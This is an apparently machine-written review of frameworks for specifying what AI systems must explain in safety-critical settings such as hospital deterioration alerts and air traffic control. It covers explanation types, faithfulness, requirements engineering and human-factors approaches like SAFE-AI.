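# Frameworks for specifying what AI systems must explain in safety-critical tasks

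## Explanations, requirements and safety-critical tasks

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods and designs meant to let people understand what an AI system did, why it did it, or what it will do next. It matters most when a person has to act on the system's output and a wrong or late action can kill or injure someone, as when a doctor reads a risk score or a driver takes back control of a car. Researchers have published dozens of frameworks for deciding what a system should explain, to whom, when and in what form. These frameworks are sets of steps, questions or categories that lead from what people need to know to a design for telling them. Judging these frameworks takes vocabulary from AI research and from requirements engineering, the practice of gathering, recording and checking what a system must do.

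### One alert, several questions

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, according to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, and delays in getting them help from more senior staff are associated with higher mortality. Many hospitals therefore use an early warning score, which turns a patient's vital signs into a number and raises an alert when the number gets too high. Some scores add up points from a table that anyone can read, while others are produced by neural networks that nobody can follow by inspection.

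Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors who worked with such alerts at two Brisbane hospitals. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts in 2019, or some 400 a day. The doctors found the score arbitrary. They wanted the probability of a definite event, such as heart and lung failure, and the size and direction of each variable's effect. The nurses cared more about how they should respond to a given score. This difference reflects their roles, since a nurse receives the alert and passes it on, while a doctor answers it and changes the treatment. The Brisbane score was a simple points-based one, so neural networks did not cause the disagreement.

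*Be Really Careful about That* reports a study in which 15 clinicians saw prototype displays. Several of them considered how the score was produced a low priority. One distinguished a screen that explains a score of three from a screen that helps with the care of the patient, calling them "two very different things". Another remarked that if age made up 95% of the score, nothing could be done about the patient's age.

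Developers worry instead about whether the model relies on something it should not. Brisbane staff complained that a single anomalous respiratory rate reading could trigger an unnecessary alert. A developer has to find that fault across thousands of records, while a nurse only needs to know that it happened with their patient.

A safety assessor looks for evidence to put on file. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes that the hazard log, a running record of what could go wrong and what guards against it, include an analysis of which variables the model depends on across all patients. Explanations of individual predictions would go into the safety case, the documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is one researcher's proposal, illustrated with a simulated sepsis alert. At the workshops behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical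 Devices* (2025), regulators asked which groups of patients a model fails, while clinicians prioritized the data and the clinical assumptions over the model's inner logic.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) classes patients as "prediction-recipients", people whom an output affects but who do not use the system. A patient might want to know whether to consent to a treatment, or afterwards why nobody came to help. XAI methods are little help with the second kind of question. They can show that a model gave a variable a large weight, but the people who chose the data and approved the result must answer whether it was right to build and use the model that way. Patients are also the least studied audience. The tests that *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed in clinical decision support had clinicians as their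 subjects.

Each of these people has an explanation need, which is something a particular person must know about the system to do a particular task. The needs differ in timing as well as content. The assessor's need arises before the system goes live, the nurse's when the alert appears, and an accident investigator's after the harm.

### Kinds of explanation

The same alert can carry quite different explanations. The invented examples below all concern one patient.

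- Feature importance ranks the inputs by how far each pushed the output up or down. SHAP, a widely used method, gives every input a number for its share in one prediction, so the screen might show that respiratory rate raised the risk most and blood pressure second. A real example for children's wards, the pCART Explainer described by CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, highlights phrases in the clinical notes such as "rapid breathing" and "grunting".
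- Similar cases put earlier patients beside the present one: of the twenty most like her, six went to intensive care within a day.
- A counterfactual gives the change that would have altered the output: with oxygen saturation at 94% instead of 89%, no alert. A junior doctor in Brisbane asked for something close to this, the chance to alter a criterion that was no cause for concern and watch the score refresh.
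- Confidence tells the reader how likely the output is to be right, for instance a 30% chance of cardiac arrest in the next twelve hours. The figure is useful only if about 30 in every 100 patients who receive it do go on to arrest, a property that statisticians call calibration.
- An account of the whole model covers what it uses, how heavily, and for which patients it does badly. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call this a global explanation and an account of a single output a local one. One way to get a global explanation is to fit a simple model, perhaps a short decision tree, that imitates the complicated one.
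- A rationale written by a language model puts reasons into sentences: her breathing has quickened since midnight while her oxygen has fallen, which is common in early sepsis. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, propose using language models in this way for readers without technical training.

### Faithfulness and ease of understanding

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output, which is separate from how easy the explanation is to understand. A nurse could not use a printout of every weight in a neural network, even though it is perfectly faithful. A short list of sensible vital signs is easy to read but may not reflect how the model produced its output.

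An explanation alone does not show whether it reports the model's reasoning correctly. Suppose a medical alert comes with a reason that makes no clinical sense. The model may have learned something wrong that the explanation reports correctly, or the model may be sound and the explanation method may have failed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that people cannot reliably tell these cases apart, because there is no independent record of the model's internal process to compare with. A sensible reason is no safer, since a poor method can produce a sensible explanation for a poor model. Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, which suggests that the field is far from an agreed test.

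The pCART Explainer shows how easily the two properties are confused. Its developers cite the clinically important phrases it highlighted as evidence of "excellent face validity", meaning that the phrases look right to someone who knows medicine. But the explainer distinguished alerts from non-alerts with a c-statistic of 0.805, so given one patient with an alert and one without, it ranks the pair correctly about four times in five. That is respectable, but some highlighted phrases could still have had little to do with why the alert went off.

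Language-model rationales widen the gap between plausibility and faithfulness, because fluent prose almost always sounds plausible. When a model explains another system's score, its explanation can be no more faithful than the information it received about that score. When it explains its own answer, the written reasoning is another output, not a record of the computation. As of 2026, this reasoning is often informative, but it can omit what influenced the answer, and models can solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. A safety argument that relies on such text needs separate evidence that the text is faithful.

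### Writing explainability down as a requirement

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be like, written so that somebody can check it. Engineers usually distinguish functional requirements, which specify a behaviour (the system shall raise an alert when the score reaches 8), from non-functional ones, which specify a quality (the system shall be available 99.9% of the time). Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) classed explainability as non-functional in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, and observed that people who demand it often don't make clear what they mean. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) argue that explainability is a functional requirement.

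Much of this dispute is about level of detail. *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* (Chazette and Schneider, 2020) treats explanations as the means by which a system achieves explainability. On that reading, "the system shall be explainable" is a non-functional requirement, and "the alert shall list the two vital signs that raised the score most" is a functional requirement that serves it and is specific enough to test.

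Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, say that an explainability requirement must specify who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form, at what level of detail, and with what acceptance criterion, meaning the test result that counts as meeting the requirement. If these details are missing, developers build different things that nobody can validate, but if they are too strict, the requirement may be impossible to build. One requirement in their study, drafted with a language model's help, was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It did not specify which parts of the interface were difficult, when the explanations should appear, or how to tell whether they had worked.

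For the ward alert, a hospital might require that when a patient's score crosses the threshold, the display show the assigned nurse, within two seconds, the two vital signs that raised the score most and how each has changed over the past twelve hours. It might also require that nine out of ten nurses in a simulated shift name both signs correctly within ten seconds. The hospital can check the first requirement's time limit with a stopwatch, but the second requirement needs a trial with nurses. Neither test shows whether the explanation is faithful to how the system computed the score. If the score comes from a points table, the hospital can check this with arithmetic. If it comes from a neural network, the hospital needs a further test, such as changing the two named signs and seeing whether the score falls as expected.

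Even this modest example shows why such requirements are hard to write, because success depends partly on whether readers understand the explanation, and readers vary. On the definition by Köhl and colleagues, information explains something only if it makes any representative of the target group understand it, so a single nurse who doesn't understand disproves the claim. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, first soften this to information that contributes to understanding, then tighten it again to "provably correct" information that does so "measurably". Testers need the effect to be measurable, but provable correctness is a demanding standard. Leue and colleagues think it achievable because they derive explanations from engineers' own models of the system, but a network that has learned from data doesn't come with such a model. *White Paper Machine Learning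 in Certified Systems* (2021) found that concrete methods for showing an explanation of a machine-learning model to be correct were still lacking.

Asking users what they want is of limited help, because people offered an explanation tend to accept it without thinking of the drawbacks at the time. Obaidi and colleagues call this a "why-not mentality". Chazette and Schneider, who surveyed 107 software users, called explanations a double-edged sword because they can make a system clearer or harder to use, depending on their design. Explainability can also conflict with security, cost and precision, as *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) notes, and in a system as complex as a self-driving car it is hard to specify which parts need explaining. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), participants at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck were unsure how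 to make explainability requirements measurable.

### What makes a task safety-critical

McDermid and colleagues use "critical" broadly, for systems that directly affect well-being, life or liberty, including those used in prison sentencing. This report uses the narrower term "safety-critical" for tasks in which a wrong or late action can cause death, injury or serious damage. Such tasks have features that change what makes an explanation good.

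Clinicians have little time to read explanations while they work. Some of those in *Be Really Careful about That* would gladly study how a score works during quiet hours, but not while triaging patients. If a hospital gets 400 alerts a day, reading each for ten seconds would take more than an hour of staff time.

The operators are also trained, and they have information that the model lacks. A ward nurse, for example, may know that a patient's blood pressure always runs low. An explanation has to fit into a judgement the operator is already forming, and it can damage that judgement. Clinicians in Brisbane warned that suggesting a diagnosis before anyone had examined the patient encourages tunnel vision.

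The errors that matter most are rare. In a hospital pilot of the Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score, Caraballo reported that scores above 60 flagged 59.8% of deteriorations and did not flag 88.5% of the other cases, yet only 17.6% of alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 40 in every 1,000 cases were real deteriorations, of which the alert caught about 24 and missed 16. It also went off for about 110 patients who were not deteriorating. Most alerts a nurse sees on such a ward are therefore false, so the explanation has to help the nurse identify the one in six that is real without making the other five more convincing. Because missed cases are rare, studying how staff behave when the system misses one also requires a great many cases or a simulator.

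Finally, apart from any legal duty to explain, someone outside the project must be persuaded that the system is safe before it goes into use. Safety assessors traditionally check a system against its specification. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that with machine learning there may be no clear specification to check against, and the learned model is hard for people to scrutinize. Explanations seem like a way to fill this gap. The white paper on certified systems uses them both to build the authority's confidence and to help the operator keep control, but one explanation may not do both.

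### From algorithms to users, and two questions to keep apart

For most of its history, XAI research started from the algorithm. Schwalbe and Finzel trace the field from John McCarthy's 1958 proposal for AI that reasons in a formal language people can read, through expert systems, to early efforts in the 1990s to make neural networks visible for debugging. The best-known methods of the 2010s, such as LIME and Grad-CAM, explained a model without specifying who would read the explanation. DARPA, the US defence research agency, made explanation for users one of two goals of its XAI programme, and in 2019 Tim Miller's review of the social sciences brought in research on how people explain things to each other. Work on measuring explanations followed. The newer approach is to start with a person and a job, work out what that person must know, and only then pick a method. However, in 2025 Bello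 and colleagues still found that most approaches put technical transparency first and that researchers often build explanations from their own point of view.

The case for these frameworks rests on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that explanations help people. For example, a nurse who sees an alert and the reasons for it would decide better than a nurse who sees only the alert. Testing this means keeping the AI system the same and varying the explanation. The second claim is that frameworks lead to better explanations, which can be tested by giving a framework to only some design teams and comparing what they all build. Either claim could be true without the other. A framework might reliably lead to clear and faithful explanations that don't change any decisions, or explanations might save lives even though competent designers would design the same ones without a framework.

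An AI system's success does not establish either claim. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a year-long trial of CONCERN, a deterioration alert that cut the risk of death by over 35% among more than 60,000 patients. The trial is strong evidence for the alert, but measuring what an explanation added would require comparing the same alert with and without it.

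## What reviews of the frameworks found, and the structure they share

XAI researchers have written at least seventy papers about frameworks, and many other papers end with a list of design principles. Several teams have sorted and counted parts of this advice. They found plenty of guidance on what an explanation should contain but very little on the job its reader is trying to do, which is nearly the opposite of the emphasis that safety-critical work needs.

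### More advice about content than about the task

Most lists of design principles come from a single user study or literature search, and their writers don't always check whether others have already made the same point. Gu and colleagues, for instance, concluded that explanations should be traceable but didn't cite Sokol and Flach, who had already concluded the same. Hughes, Jia and colleagues give this example in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2026), where they set out to learn how much of the advice overlaps.

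They searched the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for papers dated before November 2023, read 220 of them and kept 35. They found 246 principles in these papers and split those that combined two requirements. For example, a principle that explanations should be timely and suit the reader's expertise became one about timing and another about adapting to expertise. This brought the total to 330 principles, which the first author sorted into 43 codes and four broad areas.

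The largest area, with 137 principles, concerns the method and content of explanations, including which information to show, whether to use feature importance or similar cases, and how to express certainty. Another 88 principles describe qualities that a system and its explanations should have, such as being adaptable, consistent or simple enough. The remaining principles cover the people involved, including their knowledge, biases and surroundings (54), and the design process (51).

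Only three of the 330 principles are about studying the task. Seven are about evaluation with users and two about repeated rounds of design, while 19 are about the information an explanation should include and 12 about feature importance alone. A team designing the ward alert would find a good deal of guidance on whether to show similar patients, but almost none on how to learn what a nurse does in the minute after the alert goes off.

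The small counts are uncertain, though. An independent coder who received the 330 principles and the code descriptions agreed with the first author at a kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. With 43 codes to choose from, two people would agree by chance only about 3% of the time, so a kappa of 0.66 implies that the coders disagreed on roughly one principle in three. A different coder could easily have found one or six principles about the task instead of three. Some principles under neighbouring codes are also relevant to the task, but even if all 13 principles about understanding the context were counted as being about the task, they would make up just 4% of the total.

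Papers with long lists of principles also count for more in the totals. Sokol and Flach alone supplied 42 principles, about one in eight, so the totals measure how often people wrote down a piece of advice, not how many people agree with it. The search may also have missed the specialists who know most about tasks. The ACM search found only papers containing phrases such as "human centred" and "explainable AI", which engineers who analyse operators' work may never use. Fifteen of the 35 papers concern healthcare, and none is specifically about aviation, driving or industrial plant.

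The principles also don't resolve conflicts between them. Anderson and colleagues contributed four, including "be complete" and "do not overwhelm the user". Both are sensible, but a designer with room for two lines of text has to choose between them. Only three of the 330 principles concern trade-offs. Hughes and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that in time-critical systems a timely explanation may matter more than a traceable one. They also redefine human-centred XAI as "a design process". That may be what researchers want the field to be, but fewer than one in six of the principles they collected are about designing.

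Similar advice exists for explanation interfaces, the parts of a display or dialogue that present explanations to users. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers on them. Eighty of these presented an interface together with design guidelines, and ten offered only a framework. The guidelines repeatedly advise designers to start from the user, let people explore the explanation, be open about what the AI cannot do, offer both overview and detail, supply context and adapt to the individual. This advice is uncontroversial, but it would not tell a hospital what to put on the alert.

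The ten frameworks are more varied. Some match users' questions to parts of an interface. Meyer and Zhu, for example, examined 28 interfaces and found that designers often addressed "why" and "what if" questions but seldom addressed questions about how the system works or what data it takes in. Others focus on the relationship between person and machine, including trust, human values and, in Sanneman and Shah's framework, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). The rest draw on research into thinking and learning. Simkute and colleagues, for instance, recommend techniques such as cognitive forcing, which makes people work on a problem themselves before they accept an answer.

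Cappuccio and colleagues also found that, when researchers tested these interfaces on people, around 30 studies measured trust and 14 measured how well people performed the task. For a ward alert, trust alone is a poor measure of success, because a nurse who trusts every alert will do badly when five in six are false. The hospital wants appropriate reliance, meaning that staff follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and an interface can raise trust without improving reliance.

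### Studies that leave the task vague

Designers who borrow findings from user studies need to know what the users were doing. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked at 41 papers (elsewhere they say 37) in which people analysed data with help from an AI system. They tried to classify each study by who was analysing the data, why, and what sort of data it was.

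Many of the papers gave too little information for this. By the review's count, only one reported the complexity of the task, which researchers usually measure by the number of variables, and only one reported how clear-cut the cases were. People may ignore an explanation when a case is obvious and rely on it heavily when the evidence is mixed. Only 12 of the 41 papers tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for.

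The categories show that the word "task" covers very different kinds of work. Diagnostic tasks have a checkable answer about the past or present, such as whether a patient has cancer. Prognostic tasks concern the future, and the data usually lack something important, such as how much support the patient has at home. Ziadeh and Knoche add inferential tasks, which involve explaining a past or present event from incomplete data, such as why a hospital's results have got worse. They also distinguish exploring data without a hypothesis from checking a hypothesis someone already has. Most of the studies involved open exploration, although experts at work usually already have an opinion.

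The early warning alert is a prognostic task under this scheme, and the nurse who receives it has often seen the patient already. A study in which people with no prior view browse unfamiliar records may therefore have little relevance to the ward. Several of the studies also suggest that people rely on the AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Brisbane clinicians had a similar worry about tunnel vision.

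Better descriptions of tasks might also help explain why results conflict. People sometimes accept an AI system's recommendation over their own better judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Much of the evidence for it came from online crowd workers, or from experts doing tasks unrelated to their jobs. The four studies that found no automation bias all had domain experts doing realistic work. This difference may explain the conflict, but the reviewers proposed it after seeing the results, and the studies differed in many other ways. The review also gives a total of nine studies with automation bias, but its breakdown adds up to ten.

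Ziadeh and Knoche's complaint about existing guidelines is more convincing than their attempt to reconcile the experiments. They point out that advice to consider the user's goals leaves open which features should change with those goals, and how. They give a few examples of more specific guidance. When an AI system highlights part of a scan or an essay, a competent reader can judge that part for themselves. With a table of numbers, the link between the data and the prediction is much harder to see, so a reader may get more from an account of how the whole model works. Only a handful of studies support this rule, but a designer could apply it and find out if it was wrong.

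### Reviews of safety-critical work

The German Aerospace Center wants to develop an AI pilot and an AI co-controller for air traffic control, and it needs to know what these systems should tell the people working with them. To find out, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, examined 236 articles and reviewed 48 in full. They found two main groups of users. Developers need information about the model's internal operations, and end users about its results or behaviour. Within each group, needs vary in how specific, complex and urgent they are, and they depend on the setting, what the user already knows and how much attention the user can spare.

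So far this resembles the hospital, where the developer and the nurse also wanted different things, but air traffic controllers also work as a team. They share control rooms, work under time pressure, and do much of their coordination by talking. If only one of them sees why the AI proposed a turn, the colleague at the next desk has an incomplete picture. Theis and colleagues therefore want AI systems to support teamwork and communication as well as each person's situation awareness. This requirement is easy to overlook in a framework built around a single user.

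Supervision also changes what needs explaining. Controllers and pilots increasingly supervise automated processes, which leaves them outside the control loop for periods of time. When they step back in, they may need to know what the system has done over the past few minutes and what it is about to do. Most XAI methods explain the system's latest output, and such an explanation would cover only part of that.

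The aerospace review is less useful as a source of finished requirements. It deals with explainability together with acceptance, meaning people's willingness to use a technology. According to the review, information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase acceptance and trust. But an aviation authority needs evidence that controllers will catch the system's mistakes, and controllers might accept an assistant whose mistakes they miss. Theis and colleagues offer their results as input for studies of particular applications, so any given control room still needs its own requirements elicitation, which means finding out from people and documents what a system must do.

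*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) arranges the designer's choices in layers. The medical setting and the type of AI limit which explanations make sense, and all three determine how to evaluate the result. On this view, a hospital can't use the same evaluation method for every tool, because a questionnaire that suits a tool for planning treatment over several weeks may be useless for an alert that a nurse reads in passing. The reviewers derived the layers from user studies that other researchers had already run, so the model describes constraints on past work and doesn't show whether teams that follow it choose better evaluations.

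### Six linked fields

Beneath the different names, the frameworks have designers fill in much the same fields. No single framework discussed here sets out all six in this form, but together they make a chain in which each entry depends on the ones before it. With the example requirement for the ward alert, the entries might be:

1. User: the nurse assigned to the patient.
2. Task and decision: whether to call a doctor now, check the patient again in a quarter of an hour, or carry on as planned.
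3. Question: what has changed since I last saw her?
4. Content: the two vital signs that raised the score most, with their recent trend.
5. Form and timing: two lines inside the alert itself, almost as soon as it goes off.
6. Acceptance test: the simulated shift in which nurses have to name both signs.

If the user is the doctor who answers the call, almost everything further down changes. The decision is whether to alter the treatment, the question is what is likely to happen to this patient, and the content might be the probability of a definite event, as the Brisbane doctors requested. A longer display may be acceptable because the doctor has come to the bedside to think about one patient.

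When a team skips a field, whoever writes the software makes that decision instead. A team that begins with content, perhaps because its toolkit already produces SHAP values, has in effect decided that the user's question is "which inputs mattered most?", possibly without asking the nurse. According to Cappuccio and colleagues, feature importance, counterfactuals and Shapley values (the calculation behind SHAP) are the most common explanation methods in published interfaces. They are also among the easiest to add to almost any model, which may partly explain their popularity.

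The question field should also allow for the answer that no explanation is needed. Nine of the 330 principles that Hughes and colleagues collected are about asking whether an explanation is needed at all. If nurses already know what to do with a given score, an extra line of text takes time to read and doesn't help them. A framework that assumes an explanation is always needed will not lead a designer to leave it out.

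The last field is hard to fill because the test above shows only that nurses can read the display. To test their decisions, the hospital would have to count how many nurses call a doctor for patients who are deteriorating, and how many do not call one for patients who are not. That takes more cases and a more elaborate simulation, but it is much closer to what the hospital cares about. With either test, the hospital still needs to check separately that the explanation is faithful to the model.

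In practice, the results of a later step can also change an earlier one. A simulated shift might show that nurses could easily see what had changed but wanted to know how urgent the problem was. The team would then have to revise the question and redo every step after it. Sensible designers do this, but a team that has already built the display may prefer to adjust only the wording.

### How four frameworks fill the fields

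Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018) presented one of the older frameworks in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*. They reviewed work from machine learning, visualization and human-computer interaction, grouped design goals by type of user, and matched the goals to evaluation methods. From this they produced step-by-step guidelines that pair design with evaluation and include tables of recommended methods.

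*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) has a much simpler structure, organized under who, what and how. It treats explanation as a sociotechnical design process, which means designing for the people and their circumstances as well as the machine. XAIR, a 2023 framework for explanations in augmented reality, uses when, what and how. Its developers also tried it out with designers.

HERMES is a web platform that Cappuccio and colleagues built from their review. Designers can use any of six filters: application domain, type of user, AI model, AI task, explanation method and form of presentation. The platform returns guidelines from matching papers, along with the kinds of user study those papers report and the qualities the studies measured. Designers can treat the results as suggestions.

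The table compares these frameworks' main headings. "No heading" means a framework has no heading for the field, although its text may touch on the subject.

| Field | Mohseni and colleagues | *Beyond Technocratic XAI* | XAIR | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | User group | Who | No heading | Type of user |
| Task and decision | Design goal for the group | No heading | No heading | Application domain and the AI's task |
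| Question | Design goal stands in for it | What | What | No heading |
| Content | Design guidelines | What | What | Explanation method |
| Form and timing | Design guidelines; no heading for timing | How; no heading for timing | How and when | Form of presentation; no heading for timing |
| Acceptance test | Evaluation methods matched to goals | No heading | No heading | Type of study and qualities to measure |

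The task row is the weakest, even where it has an entry. Design goals such as building trust or helping someone judge the model's fairness describe what the explanation is for, but not the decision its reader faces. In HERMES, "AI task" means the machine's job, such as classification or prediction. If a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor and an administrator deciding how many beds to keep free used the same classifier, the AI task would be the same.

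The worked example for HERMES shows the difficulty, probably by accident. It describes a company whose software helps clinicians diagnose cervical cancer from MRI scans, but in the next sentence the software checks blood tests for diabetes, before the example returns to the scans. Of the four filters the company sets, only the AI task would need to change between the two products, since both use a neural network to help clinicians in healthcare. Yet a specialist looking for a tumour and a doctor reading a blood test make different decisions from different evidence. The resulting advice is to use counterfactuals or decision rules, in text, natural language or pictures, with some contextual information, which is broad enough for either product.

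### Where the frameworks differ

Much of the variety among the frameworks comes from what each leaves out. A designer could combine one that covers "who, what and how" with one that covers "when, what and how" without contradiction. Other differences would change the finished system, including where the designer begins.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* starts with the person, and contrasts this with a literature that mostly produces new methods, taxonomies of methods and ways to compare them. HERMES lets a designer start with a neural network and work outwards. That is realistic for a hospital that has already bought its model, but if the hospital has yet to choose one, starting from the model can lead the designer to overlook the best solution. For example, a points table that anyone can add up is almost trivial to explain faithfully, and the hospital may prefer it to a slightly more accurate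 network whose explanations it can't check.

Frameworks also differ on when to consider evaluation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) proposes identifying the design goal first, then designing the interface, and finally evaluating it with people. It considers the stakes at the start, because a diagnostic tool may have to satisfy strict regulation while a music recommender only has to please its listeners, but it leaves evaluation to the end. Mohseni and colleagues instead attach evaluation methods to the goals from the beginning. This suits safety-critical work better, since a team that has to name its test early will notice sooner if the goal is too vague to test. But even the frameworks that include evaluation don't give an acceptance criterion. For example, HERMES can recommend interviews and observation for a clinical tool, but it doesn't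 indicate what result would be good enough for the tool to be used on a ward.

Only XAIR gives timing its own heading. In augmented reality, an explanation that appears at the wrong moment can cover what the wearer is looking at. The same danger exists for a driver taking back control or a nurse giving a drug. In safety-critical tasks, timing can also determine whether anyone reads the explanation at all. Hughes and colleagues found eight principles about timing among their 330, but most frameworks treat it as a detail of presentation.

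How a framework classifies users also matters. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, extends earlier frameworks and adapts its design goals to two groups, AI novices and data experts. Neither label fits a ward nurse or an air traffic controller, who may know the work well but know nothing about neural networks. If a designer treats the nurse as a novice and simplifies everything, the display may explain what a fast respiratory rate means but omit the trend she wanted. Ziadeh and Knoche avoid this by recording knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI separately. The nurse then scores high on the first and perhaps low on the other two, which suggests giving her clinical detail in plain statistical language.

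### What a review can show about a framework's worth

All these reviews describe what frameworks contain rather than whether they work, which the wider field of human-computer interaction has rarely checked. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (Fang, Yatani and Hornbæk, 2026) examined 615 papers that used the word "framework" prominently, drawn from ten years of CHI, a leading conference in that field. More than half (336) created a new framework, 44 adapted an existing one, and 24 (3.9%) set out to validate one. In 11 of those 24, at least one of the validators had helped to create the framework.

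Each paper received a single label, so a paper that proposed a framework and then tested it was counted only as creating one. The 96% figure is therefore not the share of frameworks that went untested. The sample also covers every kind of interactive technology, of which XAI is a small part. Still, Fang and colleagues found that very few of the papers proposing frameworks included any validation, or even a plan for it. They remark that reviewers rarely tolerate this lack of validation for claims about systems or experiments.

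The right test for a framework depends on what it claims to do. Fang and colleagues distinguish frameworks that describe a subject, explain it, predict outcomes, prescribe actions or inspire new ideas. A descriptive framework succeeds if its categories fit the things they sort, and a literature review can be decent evidence of that. Most XAI frameworks also prescribe, because they give designers steps to follow, so testing them requires comparing design teams that use the framework with teams that don't.

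Researchers have mostly evaluated these frameworks in two ways. Some build a system according to their own framework and then evaluate the system, as Wang and colleagues did when they designed an explainable tool for a medical scenario and took it to 14 clinicians. If the clinicians like the tool, the reason may be the framework or the skill of the designers, who in this case had also invented the framework. Other researchers ask experts to review the framework or run workshops with it. This can expose confusing terms and missing steps, but an expert's approval does not show that the framework changes what anyone builds. Neither approach includes a comparison team that does the same job without the framework.

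Counting can't fill that gap. The 137 principles on explanation methods may reflect what XAI researchers find easiest to write about, and the three on tasks may be enough if competent designers study the task without being reminded. A framework with all six fields could do worse than one with three if busy engineers abandon it halfway. HERMES has the same limitation because it reports what earlier designers chose and recommended, and popular choices are not always good. Cappuccio and colleagues leave testing the platform with users to future work.

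Reviews can identify the claims that need testing, but the frameworks make this difficult too. Of the hundreds of papers that Fang and colleagues read, only two had a section on how to use the framework, and hardly any gave criteria for judging whether someone had applied it successfully. Without such criteria, when a project that followed a framework ends with a poor explanation, nobody can tell whether the framework was bad or the designers misapplied a good one.

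## Frameworks derived from human-factors theory, with a worked example

XAI frameworks are weakest on the reader's task and the acceptance test. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with machines, have worked on both for decades. Much of the field grew out of aviation, and it has methods for finding out what an operator needs to know and for testing whether the operator knows it. Three frameworks apply this research, or the psychology of decision-making, to explanations. All three start from how people think, but they would lead to noticeably different displays.

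### Three levels of explanation

As automation spread through cockpits, researchers began to study whether pilots could keep track of what the aircraft was doing. Mica Endsley, an engineer, divided this situation awareness into perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, apply the same levels to AI systems. They published a shorter version in 2020 and later added guidance on workload and trust. Their framework, SAFE-AI, has three kinds of explanation:

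- Explanations for perception cover what the system did or is doing, and what information it had to go on.
- Explanations for comprehension cover why it did that, and how the action serves its goals.
- Explanations for projection cover what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to do something else.

The main example is a rover that looks for water on another planet while an engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its research. The engineer needs to know the battery's current charge (perception), how much power it will take to reach the next stop (comprehension), and whether enough will remain for an experiment there (projection). The scientist mostly needs other information, such as how the rover classified a rock, which features led to that classification, and whether it would classify the rock differently under different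 lighting.

According to Sanneman and Shah, much XAI research concerns comprehension. A skilled engineer can sometimes use explanations aimed at comprehension to predict what will happen, for instance by subtracting the power needed for the next leg from the remaining charge. But many of these calculations are too long to do by hand in the time available, and then the system has to supply the forecast. SHAP values on a ward alert have the same limitation. A nurse who knows that respiratory rate raised the score most still doesn't know what the score will be in an hour.

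The boundaries between the levels are loose. The power for the next leg is hardly a reason for anything the rover did. A plan counts as perception when a planning program produces it, but as projection when a robot is carrying it out. This matters little in practice, because a team still records a need even if it puts it under the wrong level.

### From goals to information needs

To find out what belongs at each level, Sanneman and Shah recommend goal-directed task analysis, a method that Endsley describes for situation awareness in general. Analysts work through one job at a time:

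1. List the main goals of the job.
2. Break each goal into smaller ones.
3. List the decisions that each smaller goal requires.
4. For each decision, list what the person must perceive, comprehend and foresee.

Some items on the resulting list, such as the weather or what a colleague is doing, have nothing to do with AI. The designers pick out the items that concern the AI system's behaviour, and only then choose an explanation method. When people work in a team, the designers also ask who depends on whom, since one person may need to know what information the system has given another.

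Air traffic control is an unusually good place to try this because researchers have already analysed controllers' work several times. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) reports a goal-directed task analysis of controllers who handle aircraft between airports. *Flight to the Future* (National Academies, 1997) lists it among seven analyses of controllers' work. More recently, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analysed key air traffic jobs for the US Federal Aviation Administration, partly to improve interfaces and decision aids.

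However, a task analysis describes the current job, and a new AI system will change it. Controllers who have never worked with an AI adviser can describe what they need to know about aircraft, but they are less likely to think of asking about its assumptions about those aircraft, which may matter most. Designers probably need to repeat the analysis once controllers have a prototype to use.

### Limits on what to show

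This kind of analysis can easily produce more information needs than anyone could read about while working, so Sanneman and Shah treat it as a first draft that designers cut down according to workload. They distinguish the amount of information in a single explanation from the total number of explanations over a period, since a short message can be fine by itself but exhausting when it arrives every minute.

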